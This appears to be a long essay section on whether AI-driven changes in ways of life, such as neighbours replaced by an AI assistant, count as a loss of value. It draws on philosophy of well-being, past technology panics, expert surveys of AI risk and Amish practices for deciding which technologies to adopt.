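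Omohundro replied that he had slowly come to think of humanity and its culture as a kind of "global mind". Each person lives only briefly, but the whole persists and evolves, and perhaps people should try to preserve and enhance it. A language persists in much the same way. No generation of English speakers lost its language, even though a speaker from a thousand years ago could not follow a conversation in London today.

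But a culture can survive the loss of many of its parts, so Omohundro's reply gives little help in judging the loss of any particular part. English speakers gradually stopped using "thou", which had let them mark closeness much as French speakers do with "tu". English survived, and hardly anyone misses the word, but we still need a standard to judge whether English speakers lost something valuable.

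### When each generation prefers its own life

Suppose people on a street used to ask their neighbors for help with a form, a recipe or a feverish child. Their grandchildren ask an AI assistant, which gives better answers, and barely know their neighbors. The grandparents valued knowing everyone on the street, while the grandchildren value privacy and not owing favors. Each generation scores both ways of life from 0 to 10.

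| | Life with neighbors | Life with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| By the grandparents' standards | 10 | 6 |
| By the grandchildren's standards | 5 | 8 |

The change was a four-point loss by the grandparents' standards and a three-point gain by the grandchildren's. Each generation approves of its own life, so neither can settle alone whether the change was a loss.

Adding up the scores doesn't settle it either, because a point may not mean the same to both generations. The old life totals 15 and the new one 14, which is a small loss if their points count equally. But if one of the grandchildren's points is worth two of their grandparents', the totals become 20 and 22, which is a gain.

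The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, deals with a similar problem within one life. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate may expect the choice to change their values. Pettigrew suggests that they think of themselves as a group of selves with different values and combine those values to decide. If the street's scores are comparable, the old life scores higher overall whenever the grandparents' standards get more than three-sevenths of the weight, or about 43 percent. Someone still has to choose that weight, and trading one generation's values against another's is harder to justify than making trade-offs within a single life.

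Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argued that what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it, not how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. He was writing about individual choices such as marriage, but applied to the street, his view would leave only two scores to compare, the grandparents' 10 and the grandchildren's 8. That is a loss of two points, if the scores are comparable. If the grandchildren had been easier to please and given an otherwise identical life a 10, there would have been no loss.

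### Four ways to judge the change

One could trust the grandparents, who loved their life and saw it disappear. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, gives some support for taking people's existing attitudes seriously. He asks whether he would be better off as a great basketball player than as a decent philosopher. The player would love that life, but Nebel loves philosophy and has little athletic ambition, and he sees no reason to set those attitudes aside when judging what is good for him. By the same reasoning, the grandparents' standards are a good guide to what was good for the grandparents themselves.

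Grandparents' preferences are a worse guide to what is good for their grandchildren than to what is good for themselves. There is also no particular reason to treat their preferences as the standard, since their own grandparents may have been just as dismayed by an earlier change, such as neighbors no longer going to church together. If earlier preferences always determined whether a change was a loss, people could never improve their values, because every improvement would look like a decline to those who held the old ones.

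The grandchildren have a strong claim to decide whether the change is a loss, since they are living the new life. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, supplies the usual names for theories of what makes a life go well. On desire-fulfilment theories, the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils their desires. The grandchildren have the privacy and good answers they want.

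But people's desires can adjust to what is available. Nebel discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a housewife who is dominated by her husband and has learned to want little else. Hardly anyone would conclude that domination is good for her. Nebel also distinguishes whether it is good for a person to have a wish from whether the thing they wish for is good. A poor singer who stops dreaming of the opera saves herself disappointment, but life as a great singer might still have been better for her. Likewise, the grandchildren may be happier for not missing their neighbors, but that doesn't show that neighbors had nothing to offer them. Their approval is even weaker evidence that nothing was lost if the company that sells the assistant has encouraged that approval.

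John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two kinds of pleasure by asking people who have experienced both. He was trying to improve on the simple view that a life is better the more pleasure it contains, measured by duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the problem with that view through a choice between eighty years as a human and a life of any length as an oyster that feels faint pleasure. On the simple view, a long enough oyster life would be better, but many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Mill held that some pleasures are of higher quality, and that "competent judges" who know both kinds will choose them.

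In the street example, the competent judges would be people who grew up asking their neighbors and now use the assistant. The definition of value loss calls for roughly this kind of judgment with the words "on reflection." But someone who learned to enjoy neighbors at six may find the assistant cold for that reason alone, and someone who grew up with the assistant and moved to a sociable street at forty might find the neighbors nosy. People who have experienced both lives may therefore judge them differently depending on which came first.

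The philosopher David Sobel argued against the idea of a fully informed judge in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), which the forum post *Against Utilitarianism* discusses. One difficulty is that some lives depend on the people living them not knowing the alternatives. The grandparents went next door because they had nowhere else to go. A person who has used the assistant can visit a neighbor, but can't experience needing one in the same way. And a volunteer can't try out the old street for a month if nobody else on it takes part.

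Finally, one could list things that are good for anyone, whether or not they want them. Parfit called theories of this kind objective list theories. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as one version, contains positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Such a list can explain what is wrong in the life of Sen's housewife even if she is content. The grandchildren, too, might lack something that would be good for them, even if they don't want it.

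A list is less helpful for weighing a gain against a loss. The grandchildren may have fewer relationships but accomplish more. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon counts both personal relations and success in one's aims as part of a good life, but he doubts that any theory can explain how to compare them, since so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in reply that people do make such comparisons, for example when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. But two people can weigh the same job differently without either making a mistake. A list that applies to everyone also has to be general. It may include relationships but not neighbors, and the grandchildren might have close friends in other towns.

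None of these approaches is reliable alone, but researchers can use a list and the judgment of experienced people to partly correct each other. If people who have known both lives miss the old street, and the grandchildren have fewer close relationships of any kind, there is good reason to call the change a loss even if the grandchildren are content. If the grandchildren have as many close friends as their grandparents had, the older people may be missing their own youth. Researchers can count close friends more easily than they can decide whose standards are right.

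### Would more of it be better?

People may also prefer their own way of life because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 percent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent chose to keep it, and 5.8 percent wanted the more reliable one.

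Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for something because it is how things already are. They propose the reversal test to detect it. Someone who thinks it would be bad to reduce something should ask whether it would also be bad to increase it. If they think so, they should explain why the present amount is better than either. Usually only a few of the many possible amounts are better than the ones on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of them.

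Their main example is human intelligence. Many people who oppose raising it, even by medically safe means, would also oppose lowering it. But the test applies to almost anything that can increase or decrease, including some of the things Omohundro worried about. A father who regrets that his daughter writes less by hand than he did could ask whether he should have written more by hand himself. If he thinks not, he needs a reason why the amount he wrote as a child was right. By contrast, many people who would hate to see less of their friends would also like to see more of them, so their objection passes the test easily.

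Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep things as they are. For example, switching to the metric system might cost the United States more than it gained, even though the metric system is better. They add that such transition costs are easy to exaggerate, because they occur once while the benefits continue. On the street, the older residents bear most of the burden, and any benefits go to everyone who comes later.

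Evolution can also give a reason to keep something as it is. It has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. But the taste for sugar that helped people when food was scarce now makes them ill. Long-lived customs may also be well adapted, unless the conditions they suited have changed. Going next door for advice suited a street without telephones, but that alone is no reason to continue it once people have them.

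Risk is another possible reason to refuse a change, but Bostrom and Ord reply that an uncertain change could bring unexpected gains as well as losses. They imagine early ape-like human ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The ancestors could not have foreseen music, humor or poetry, all of which are on Omohundro's list of precious things.

Bostrom and Ord also have a version of the test that accounts for such reasons. Suppose a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people use a safe, permanent gene therapy to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that the therapy would therefore have been a good idea even without the poison.

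The same reasoning could be used in favor of the assistant. Suppose the street's most helpful residents move away, and the others replace their advice with the assistant's. Later, equally helpful people move in. Few residents would then give up the assistant, so it seems they should have welcomed it from the start. But this argument considers only how much good advice people get, and the grandparents could answer that they care about how often neighbors talk, which the assistant reduces even as it improves the advice. The result of the test therefore depends on what one measures. Clarke (2016) also argued, in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize.

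They concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes. If someone sees friends for five hours a week, it would be surprising if both four and six hours were worse, but not if both zero and forty were. Someone who opposes a small decline in a custom may therefore need to justify that view, but someone who fears that AI will end the custom altogether has much less to justify.

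### Reasons to keep what already exists

Nebel defends some preferences for the status quo by drawing on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought people have a reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something as good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. However wonderful the new children are, they don't make up for the ones who died. Nebel suggests that a culture or an institution can be valuable in a somewhat similar way, as the particular thing it is.

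According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he distinguished this particular value from the personal value something has because of its relationship to someone. The street's old customs might have both kinds of value for the grandparents, but their grandchildren, who never took part, would have no personal tie to the customs.

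If Cohen is right, a person can oppose both more and less of something without being biased, because either change might destroy something valuable that exists. Nebel thinks this reason can be outweighed, so it is only a partial answer to Bostrom and Ord. Sass (2021) argued in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that many of Cohen's examples can be explained without a special bias toward what exists. An old thing may be more valuable than its replacement because of its historical significance.

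Cohen's principle could also explain why each generation on the street prefers its own life. Suppose each way of life is worth 7 points, and whichever one exists gets 2 more because people have reason to keep it. Before the change, the old life is worth 9 and the new one 7. Afterwards the figures are reversed. The grandparents and grandchildren would then be right to prefer different lives, even though they agree completely about what is valuable. The grandparents would have a reason to resist the change, but once the new life exists, the grandchildren would have a similar reason to keep it.

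This means Omohundro's argument for protecting something is strongest while people still do it. Those who want to revive it later need a stronger argument, for example that life is worse without it by the standards of people who have lived both ways.

### What past alarms can show

People have often predicted that a new technology would ruin something they valued. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful because they will rely on it instead of their own memories. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes many later alarms, including an eighteenth-century fear of "reading mania" among novel readers.

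In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio was worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". She noticed that parents had felt similarly about films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks. In 1941 Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for making children maladjusted. His work helped lead to restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression continued, and critics later blamed television, video games and song lyrics.

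Some worries about AI may look equally foolish in fifty years. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* raises this possibility, citing research on "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones. This history is a reason to doubt confident predictions of widespread illness or crime. Preston's listeners grew up, and many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

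But Orben's account is a reason to be cautious about the lesson. In her cycle, a new technology worries people, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory, so they repeat the questions asked about the previous technology. Before they can answer them, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. Orben thinks this wastes research and delays useful policy. She doesn't argue that the old alarms were right, but in her account people lost interest in them before evidence had settled them.

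Socrates' prediction may even have come true. Few people today can recite a long poem, and most look up what they once would have had to remember. They don't mind, because writing gave them so much in return. Anyone who calls his warning a false alarm is therefore judging the change by the standards of people who grew up with books. He was at least partly right by the standards of a culture that prized memory.

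People's later silence is also weak evidence that a change was harmless if they forget what they have lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a past change had a 50 percent chance of being a real loss, and that nobody complains about it eighty years later. If people remember well, they might be silent about 90 percent of harmless changes but only 20 percent of real losses, so their silence raises the chance that the change was harmless from 50 to 82 percent. But if they forget most losses and are silent about 80 percent of them, the chance rises only to 53 percent.

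*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. They may have learned that it is harmless, or they may have adjusted to its effects, and we can't tell which from their opinions alone. People also remember a biased sample of past warnings about technology. Early warnings about leaded gasoline turned out to be right, so people don't cite them as examples of technology panics.

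The alarms may still be wrong, because silence is poor evidence either way about whether something was lost. Letters, diaries and old surveys of how people spent their time are better evidence, because they date from before people could adjust to the change.

### Whose values count

Even people of the same generation may disagree about what was worth keeping. Suppose the old street had 100 residents. Sixty found it warm and helpful, and they score it 10 and life with the assistant 6. The other 40, women who did most of the helping and newcomers whom nobody helped, score the old street 2 and life with the assistant 8.

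Both ways of life then have an average score of 6.8. The majority prefers the old street, but the worst-off residents gain from the change, which raises the lowest score from 2 to 6. People who agree on these scores still have to decide whether to follow the majority or give priority to those who were worst off. They may also hear mostly from the 60 who preferred the old street, since those residents are more likely to write fond memoirs of it.

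Some practices disappeared because they were unjust. A wealthy family in 1900 might have had time for long letters and long dinners because servants did the housework, and its grandchildren may have had less time for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what is good for a person from what is morally good. Losing the letters and dinners was a loss to the family, but it was still morally right that the servants found better work. Cohen's principle doesn't support keeping the old arrangement, since it applies only to valuable things, and Nebel notes that keeping things as they are sometimes preserves an injustice.

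It matters whether the injustice lay in the practice itself or only in who could enjoy it. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would have been better if nobody had learned to read when only elites were taught. Hardly anyone thinks so, and the better remedy was to teach everyone else. Long dinners with friends are similar, because people who have the time can enjoy them without servants by sharing the cooking. Having a servant always on call is different, because it depended on another person having little freedom.

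When people regret the loss of an old custom, it helps to ask which part of it they miss. The grandchildren of the street's residents could start a weekly supper that includes newcomers and doesn't expect the women to cook. The people who gave the old street a score of 2 would be good people to consult on how to run the supper.

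## How much weight experts give the concern

AI researchers have no special authority on whether it is a loss when neighbours stop depending on one another, but they are better placed to judge how likely AI is to cause such changes and how these compare with its other dangers. Since the 2016 survey of 33 researchers, several much larger projects have collected expert opinion on AI risks. None included a question about value loss by name, so this section uses results for the nearest categories.

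### The nearest entries in the MIT repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they built MIT's database of the same name. They searched for documents that classify AI risks, extracted each risk and sorted the risks into 24 categories. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and it has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74.

Three of the categories come close to value loss:

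- "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand over key decisions to AI and become less able to think for themselves or shape a fulfilling life.
- "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" covers people appreciating human skill less because AI-made work is everywhere, and culture becoming more uniform.
- "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but also cases such as trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency.

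In the March 2025 version, 33 percent of the documents mentioned loss of agency, 35 percent mentioned devaluation of effort and 32 percent mentioned overreliance, or roughly 21 to 23 documents each. These shares are about average, since a typical document covered eight of the 24 categories, or a third of them. The most common category, unfair discrimination, appeared in 63 percent of the documents.

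People who write lists of AI risks mention something like value loss fairly often. But how often they mention it doesn't show how serious they think it is, since anyone trying to write a complete list will include risks they consider minor. Later lists also borrow from earlier ones.

The categories also split up Omohundro's argument. Slattery and colleagues define "competitive dynamics" as a race in which developers or states release unsafe and error-prone systems. This definition leaves out most of what Dafoe meant by value erosion, such as a school that drops lessons on hard problems to keep up with its neighbors. No category covers people who stop wanting what they have lost, either.

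### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the same 24 categories of risk would do between 2025 and 2030. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

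Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and organizations would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

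| Risk | Rank by average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation | Documents that mention it, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | 21.5% | 12% | 25% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st | 21.0% | 12% | 57% |
| Competitive dynamics | Joint 1st | 16.6% | 7% | 21% |
| Power centralization | 4th | 18.0% | 11% | 41% |
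| False information | 5th | 12.8% | 5–10% | 37% |
| Loss of human agency | Below 5th | Over 5% | 5–10% | 33% |
| Devaluation of human effort | Below 5th | Over 5% | 5–10% | 35% |
| Overreliance | 20th | Over 5% | 5–10% | 32% |

The order of the top five means little, because their average scores ran only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The gap between those five and overreliance is more informative. Competitive dynamics shared first place although few documents mention them, which gives some support to the second step of Omohundro's argument. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, described competitive dynamics to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). However, the experts were rating the release of unsafe systems, so their answers don't show that they expect competition to erode friendship or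 the love of learning.

A chance of at least 5 percent that the devaluation of human effort will be catastrophic by 2030 may sound surprisingly high. But all 24 risks scored at least 5 percent, even with mitigation, and the figure depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm:

- physical harm
- damage to infrastructure
- damage to property
- financial loss
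- environmental damage
- toxic or malicious content
- unequal treatment
- violations of human or civil rights
- damage to democratic norms
- loss of privacy

If a risk could cause several of the ten harms, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to rate the most severe. None of the ten is about friendship, skill or a sense of purpose, so experts worried about those had to rate a different harm. When rating loss of human agency, one expert cited financial losses of more than $10,000 that had already occurred, and another cited suicides linked to the daily use of AI as a companion or therapist. The scale might not record other losses, such as a pupil never learning to enjoy hard problems.

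The scale can also count something as a catastrophe when most people are better off. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would together lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. This could happen even in a future that was good for people overall.

A similar problem affects the study's ratings of 14 economic sectors. The study grouped civic, social and religious organizations with hotels, restaurants and hair salons, and experts rated this sector among the least vulnerable to AI. A choir or a board game club would probably belong there, but few experts are likely to have thought of one when they rated it.

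Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance ranked eighth, compared with 20th by severity. Both questions covered the same five years, so the time frame can't explain the difference. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been more aware of some risks outside their own fields, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale didn't fully capture. The second explanation would fit value loss well, but the study can't show which is right.

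The experts disagreed about who should deal with loss of agency. For most risks, they thought users and the public were the most vulnerable, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments had the most responsibility. But for loss of agency, one expert gave users the main responsibility and wanted them to think more critically before delegating a decision. Another gave it to developers, because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep.

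The panel was not a random sample of AI experts. Saeri and colleagues recruited people through their own database, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. People who choose to work on AI risk are probably more worried about it than other AI researchers. In earlier forecasting studies, subject experts also often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. The Delphi figures are therefore more useful for comparing risks than as forecasts. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also advises against combining them into one overall probability, because the categories overlap.

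### What a five-year horizon leaves out

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period so that experts could base their answers on visible trends. They thought ten or fifteen years would add a lot of uncertainty without clearly making the results more useful. Five years is reasonable for cyberattacks, which can do all their damage in a week, but it makes slow harms look smaller.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyberattack does 20 units of damage at once, while the decline of neighborliness does one unit a year for 60 years. The attack does four times as much damage as the decline over five years, but the decline does three times as much over 60. Some losses of what people value may not show up in the first five years at all. A child who started school at six in September 2025 will be only eleven when the study's period ends, too early to know whether she will enjoy hard problems as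 an adult. In the 2016 survey, mismanagement also drew more answers over 100 years than over 20, though the sample was tiny.

A slow harm can still call for early action. One expert in the Delphi study chose loss of agency as a top concern because "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might fall within the next five years. The expert feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to switch them off when something went wrong. This reasoning resembles the Collingridge dilemma. Someone who reasons this way might give loss of agency a low severity score for 2030 and still want governments to deal with it first.

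### Elon University's expert panels

For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, surveyed about 300 technology experts on how AI would affect twelve human traits and abilities over the next decade. For nine of them, more experts expected mostly negative change than mostly positive change. These included empathy and moral judgment, social and emotional intelligence, the capacity to think deeply, and people's sense of identity and purpose. The three exceptions were curiosity and the capacity to learn, decision-making and problem-solving, and innovative thinking and creativity.

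The experts were worried about the traits that support friendship and caring for others, but they were more hopeful about curiosity and creativity. All four are on Omohundro's list of precious qualities. Their hope about learning is plausible if people use AI for extra practice, as the students in Nigeria did.

In the center's next study, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report that loss of human agency was the experts' greatest worry. Many of the essayists also predicted that people would lose social skills as they spent more time with AI companions built to please them. The forecaster Paul Saffo expected AI companions to be so tempting that people would choose never to be alone, and would realize too late that solitude was essential to being human.

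Forty-five percent of the experts expected people to be "a little" or "not at all" resilient once AI played a much larger part in their lives, and about half expected them to be somewhat or very resilient. Many also wrote that most people would passively accept AI's influence and so feel no need to be resilient. This acceptance resembles the fourth step of Omohundro's argument, in which people's wishes adjust to what is left.

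These studies show that many well-informed people share something like his concern, but they can't show how common it is among experts. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 people, of whom 386 answered at least one question and 251 wrote a response to an open question. They call this a non-scientific canvassing of a nonrandom sample. Suppose that a fifth of 4,000 invited experts were worried about loss of agency, and that 20 percent of the worried experts replied but only 7 percent of the others did. Then 42 percent of the 384 respondents would be worried, about twice the true share. Inviting more people in the same way wouldn't correct this.

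The topic probably influenced the essays as well. Asking about resilience suggests that there is something to withstand, and the same experts would have written different essays if asked what people hope to gain from AI. The essays may also resemble one another because some writers used language models. Of the 197 writers who answered a question about this, 26 percent said they had used one at least somewhat in writing their essays.

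### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sampled from a more clearly defined group. At University College London, they compiled a list of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, then invited 99,516 of them at random. They analyzed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. The response rate was 7.6 percent, so people with strong opinions may again be overrepresented, but the researchers didn't choose whom to invite by reputation or interest in risk. The answers are more than two years old and predate most of the trials on skills and companionship.

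In one question, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to choose as many as they liked from a list of possible negative effects. The list came from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, so the two groups' answers could be compared. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers' fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction, and the public's was worse customer service.

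The researchers who chose reduced social interaction can't all have been pessimists about AI, since 87 percent of those surveyed thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. The public's fourth choice may partly reflect how people encountered AI in 2023, when a company's chatbot was often the most obvious example. The comparison between the two groups is rough because the researchers were surveyed worldwide and the public only in Britain, though O'Donovan and colleagues found no major differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

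They also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories afterwards.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Deskilling | 2.3% |
| Loss or devaluing of creativity | 1.0% |
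| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Reduced social interaction had no category of its own, so researchers who mentioned it may have been counted under "general societal impacts", which included changes to relationships and norms as well as political division.

The three categories closest to value loss are deskilling, creativity and disempowerment. Together they account for at most 4.3 percent of answers, since one answer could count under several headings, and would rank around ninth. Adding all the general societal impacts would raise the total to as much as 9.5 percent and the rank to third, ahead of misinformation. Many of the societal-impact answers were probably about other things, so third is too high, but the ranking depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries. Worries about very powerful AI are also spread over several categories, including existential risk and alignment.

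### What the form of the question changes

Reduced social interaction did well on the list but rarely came up in the open answers. Survey researchers have long known that this can happen. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave an example in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), from a question about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62 percent of people chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only about 5 percent said anything similar when they had to answer in their own words.

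A list can remind people of something they care about but wouldn't have thought to mention. It can also suggest a concern they didn't have, and ticking a box takes little effort, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. People answering an open question are more likely to mention worries that are already in the news and have a name, such as fake videos or job losses. Someone who had noticed that his colleagues no longer asked each other for help might not think of that as an AI risk.

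The London question also asked for only one worry. If everybody's second-greatest worry were that people would spend less time together, nobody would have given that answer, though it might have come first on a list that allowed several choices. A diffuse concern is especially likely to be a common second choice, because it seldom seems as urgent as cybercrime.

A survey to measure value loss could describe a particular change, such as most pupils no longer wanting to work on hard problems by 2055. It could ask AI and education researchers how likely the change is, then separately ask people, including adults who enjoy such problems and adults who never did, whether it would be a loss. In the existing surveys, an expert who thinks the change is unlikely and one who thinks it is certain but harmless can give the same answer.

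## What managing technology better would involve

Even if every expert agreed that AI tutors would put most pupils off hard problems, and everyone else agreed that this was a loss, someone would still have to prevent it. Teachers, companies, legislators and groups of governments could each help, but they know different things and can act at different times. Some measures work when a single school or country adopts them, while others work only if rival schools or countries adopt them too.

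| Approach | Who decides | When | Do rivals have to act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public deliberation and research | Citizens and legislators, with researchers' advice | Ideally before people depend on the technology | Not to hold the debate, but often to act on it |
| Amish church rules | Church members and their ministers | After watching outsiders use it | Members do, outsiders don't |
| Value sensitive design | Designers, after consulting those affected | During design and after release | Only if the result is less competitive |
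| Age limits and chatbot laws | Legislators and regulators | Usually after the product is popular | Yes, but the law makes them |
| A pause or a "long reflection" | Governments or all leading developers | Before a step that is hard to reverse | Yes |

### Omohundro's proposals

When Goertzel asked in 2011 what society could already do about the risks of new technology, Omohundro named four things: more study of social systems, better systems for public discussion and decision-making, deeper inquiry into human values, and better mathematical methods for checking computer systems. The first three matter more for protecting what people value, because mathematical checking can make a machine safer but can't settle which parts of life to protect.

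Omohundro based his hopes for public discussion on Wikipedia and on blogs by people who know a subject well. His main example was Denise Minger, a 22-year-old English major who reanalyzed the data behind *The China Study*, an influential book on nutrition, and concluded that the data didn't support the book's claims. Her blog post started a wide debate and, in his view, changed many people's minds. But Minger was checking a factual claim against data that others could examine too. That kind of checking may not settle whether a street is worse off with an AI assistant, because people who disagree about that may agree on all the facts.

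Denmark's consensus conferences were designed for questions that involve values as well as facts. A small panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts for several days and then wrote recommendations. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament left animal gene technology out of its first national biotechnology research program. The panel met early enough to influence the program, but it could only advise. The board that ran the conferences also depended on public funding, which the government decided to end in 2011.

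Omohundro thought the best outcome would be technology that first helped people with their shared psychological problems. There is some evidence that AI can help groups deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But if a single AI mediated every debate in a country, it could also make people's opinions more alike, as shared AI advice does in Qiu and colleagues' model.

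Research on social systems may come too late to be useful. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that its arrival slightly worsened students' mental health. This is unusually good evidence, but Facebook had nearly three billion users by the time they published it.

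Omohundro didn't explain how to inquire into human values. A modest start would be to record how people live and what they like about it before a new technology arrives, since they may later forget. One country could fund this alone, but it would find it harder to act on the results if its rivals didn't do the same.

### How Amish communities decide

The Amish are a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, best known for traveling by horse and buggy. They don't consider technology evil, but they fear that uncontrolled technology would undermine their traditions. According to Elizabethtown College, which has long studied them, they reject television and radio outright but readily buy gas grills and many shop tools. Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, adds that they require a technology to reinforce their culture and religion, which is a stricter test than doing no harm.

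Each local church has its own rules, the Ordnung, and practice varies a good deal. The decisions still tend to follow a pattern:

1. Members watch what happens when outsiders adopt a technology. Jameson Wetmore, who trained as an engineer and now studies technology and society, says the Amish use everyone else as an experiment.
2. Some members try it, with or without permission.
3. Ministers and members discuss what it is doing to families and to the church.
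4. The church accepts it, rejects it or allows it under certain conditions.

Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s, according to Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who studied the Amish for decades. Their churches banned home telephones around 1910 but later allowed shared ones in sheds and outbuildings. People could then call a doctor or a customer without bringing the telephone into family life.

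The Amish ban on owning cars is another example. Kraybill explains in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* that the ban is meant to keep the community close-knit and face to face. A family that travels by buggy has to find its friends, work and church nearby. Members may still accept a lift, and CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* notes that riding with a neighbor can strengthen that relationship.

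In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems, a media researcher who spent three years studying Amish communities in Indiana, describes a more recent decision. About 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed to make calls. Several ministers wanted members to give up their cell phones, because private messages could lead to affairs and smartphones gave access to pornography. The settlement came up with the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or reach the internet. It is also awkward to carry, the crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation.

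The black-box phone does what the crews needed and leaves out what the ministers feared. A tutor that gives hints but not answers would be a similar compromise. The Amish also consider what a device could lead to. Peaceful Societies, summarizing Wetmore's article, gives the example of inverters, which supply ordinary electricity from a battery. An inverter that runs something harmless could also run a television.

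By common estimates, around 85 percent of Amish children choose to join the church as adults, which suggests that the system preserves a life many of them want. But leaving is hard. Amish children usually finish school at about 14, and Ems writes that shunning, in which the community avoids people it has expelled, can be devastating. She also mentions limited medicine and strictly enforced gender roles. The high rate of joining therefore doesn't show how many members would choose this life if leaving were easy.

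Many members also break the rules. Ems often met people who owned a cell phone although their church forbade it, and one minister used a smartphone and Facebook. Ems interprets this as healthy flexibility, since families and churches keep talking about proper use. It could also mean that the rule is slowly failing. She interviewed about 30 leading members, who may have viewed the arrangement more favorably than a teenager or an unhappy wife would.

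### What a competitive economy lacks

An Amish church can make one rule for everyone who might gain by going against the group. Such a rule could have saved the board game club by keeping the AI opponent out of everyone's house, though the first four members who left would each have been one point worse off.

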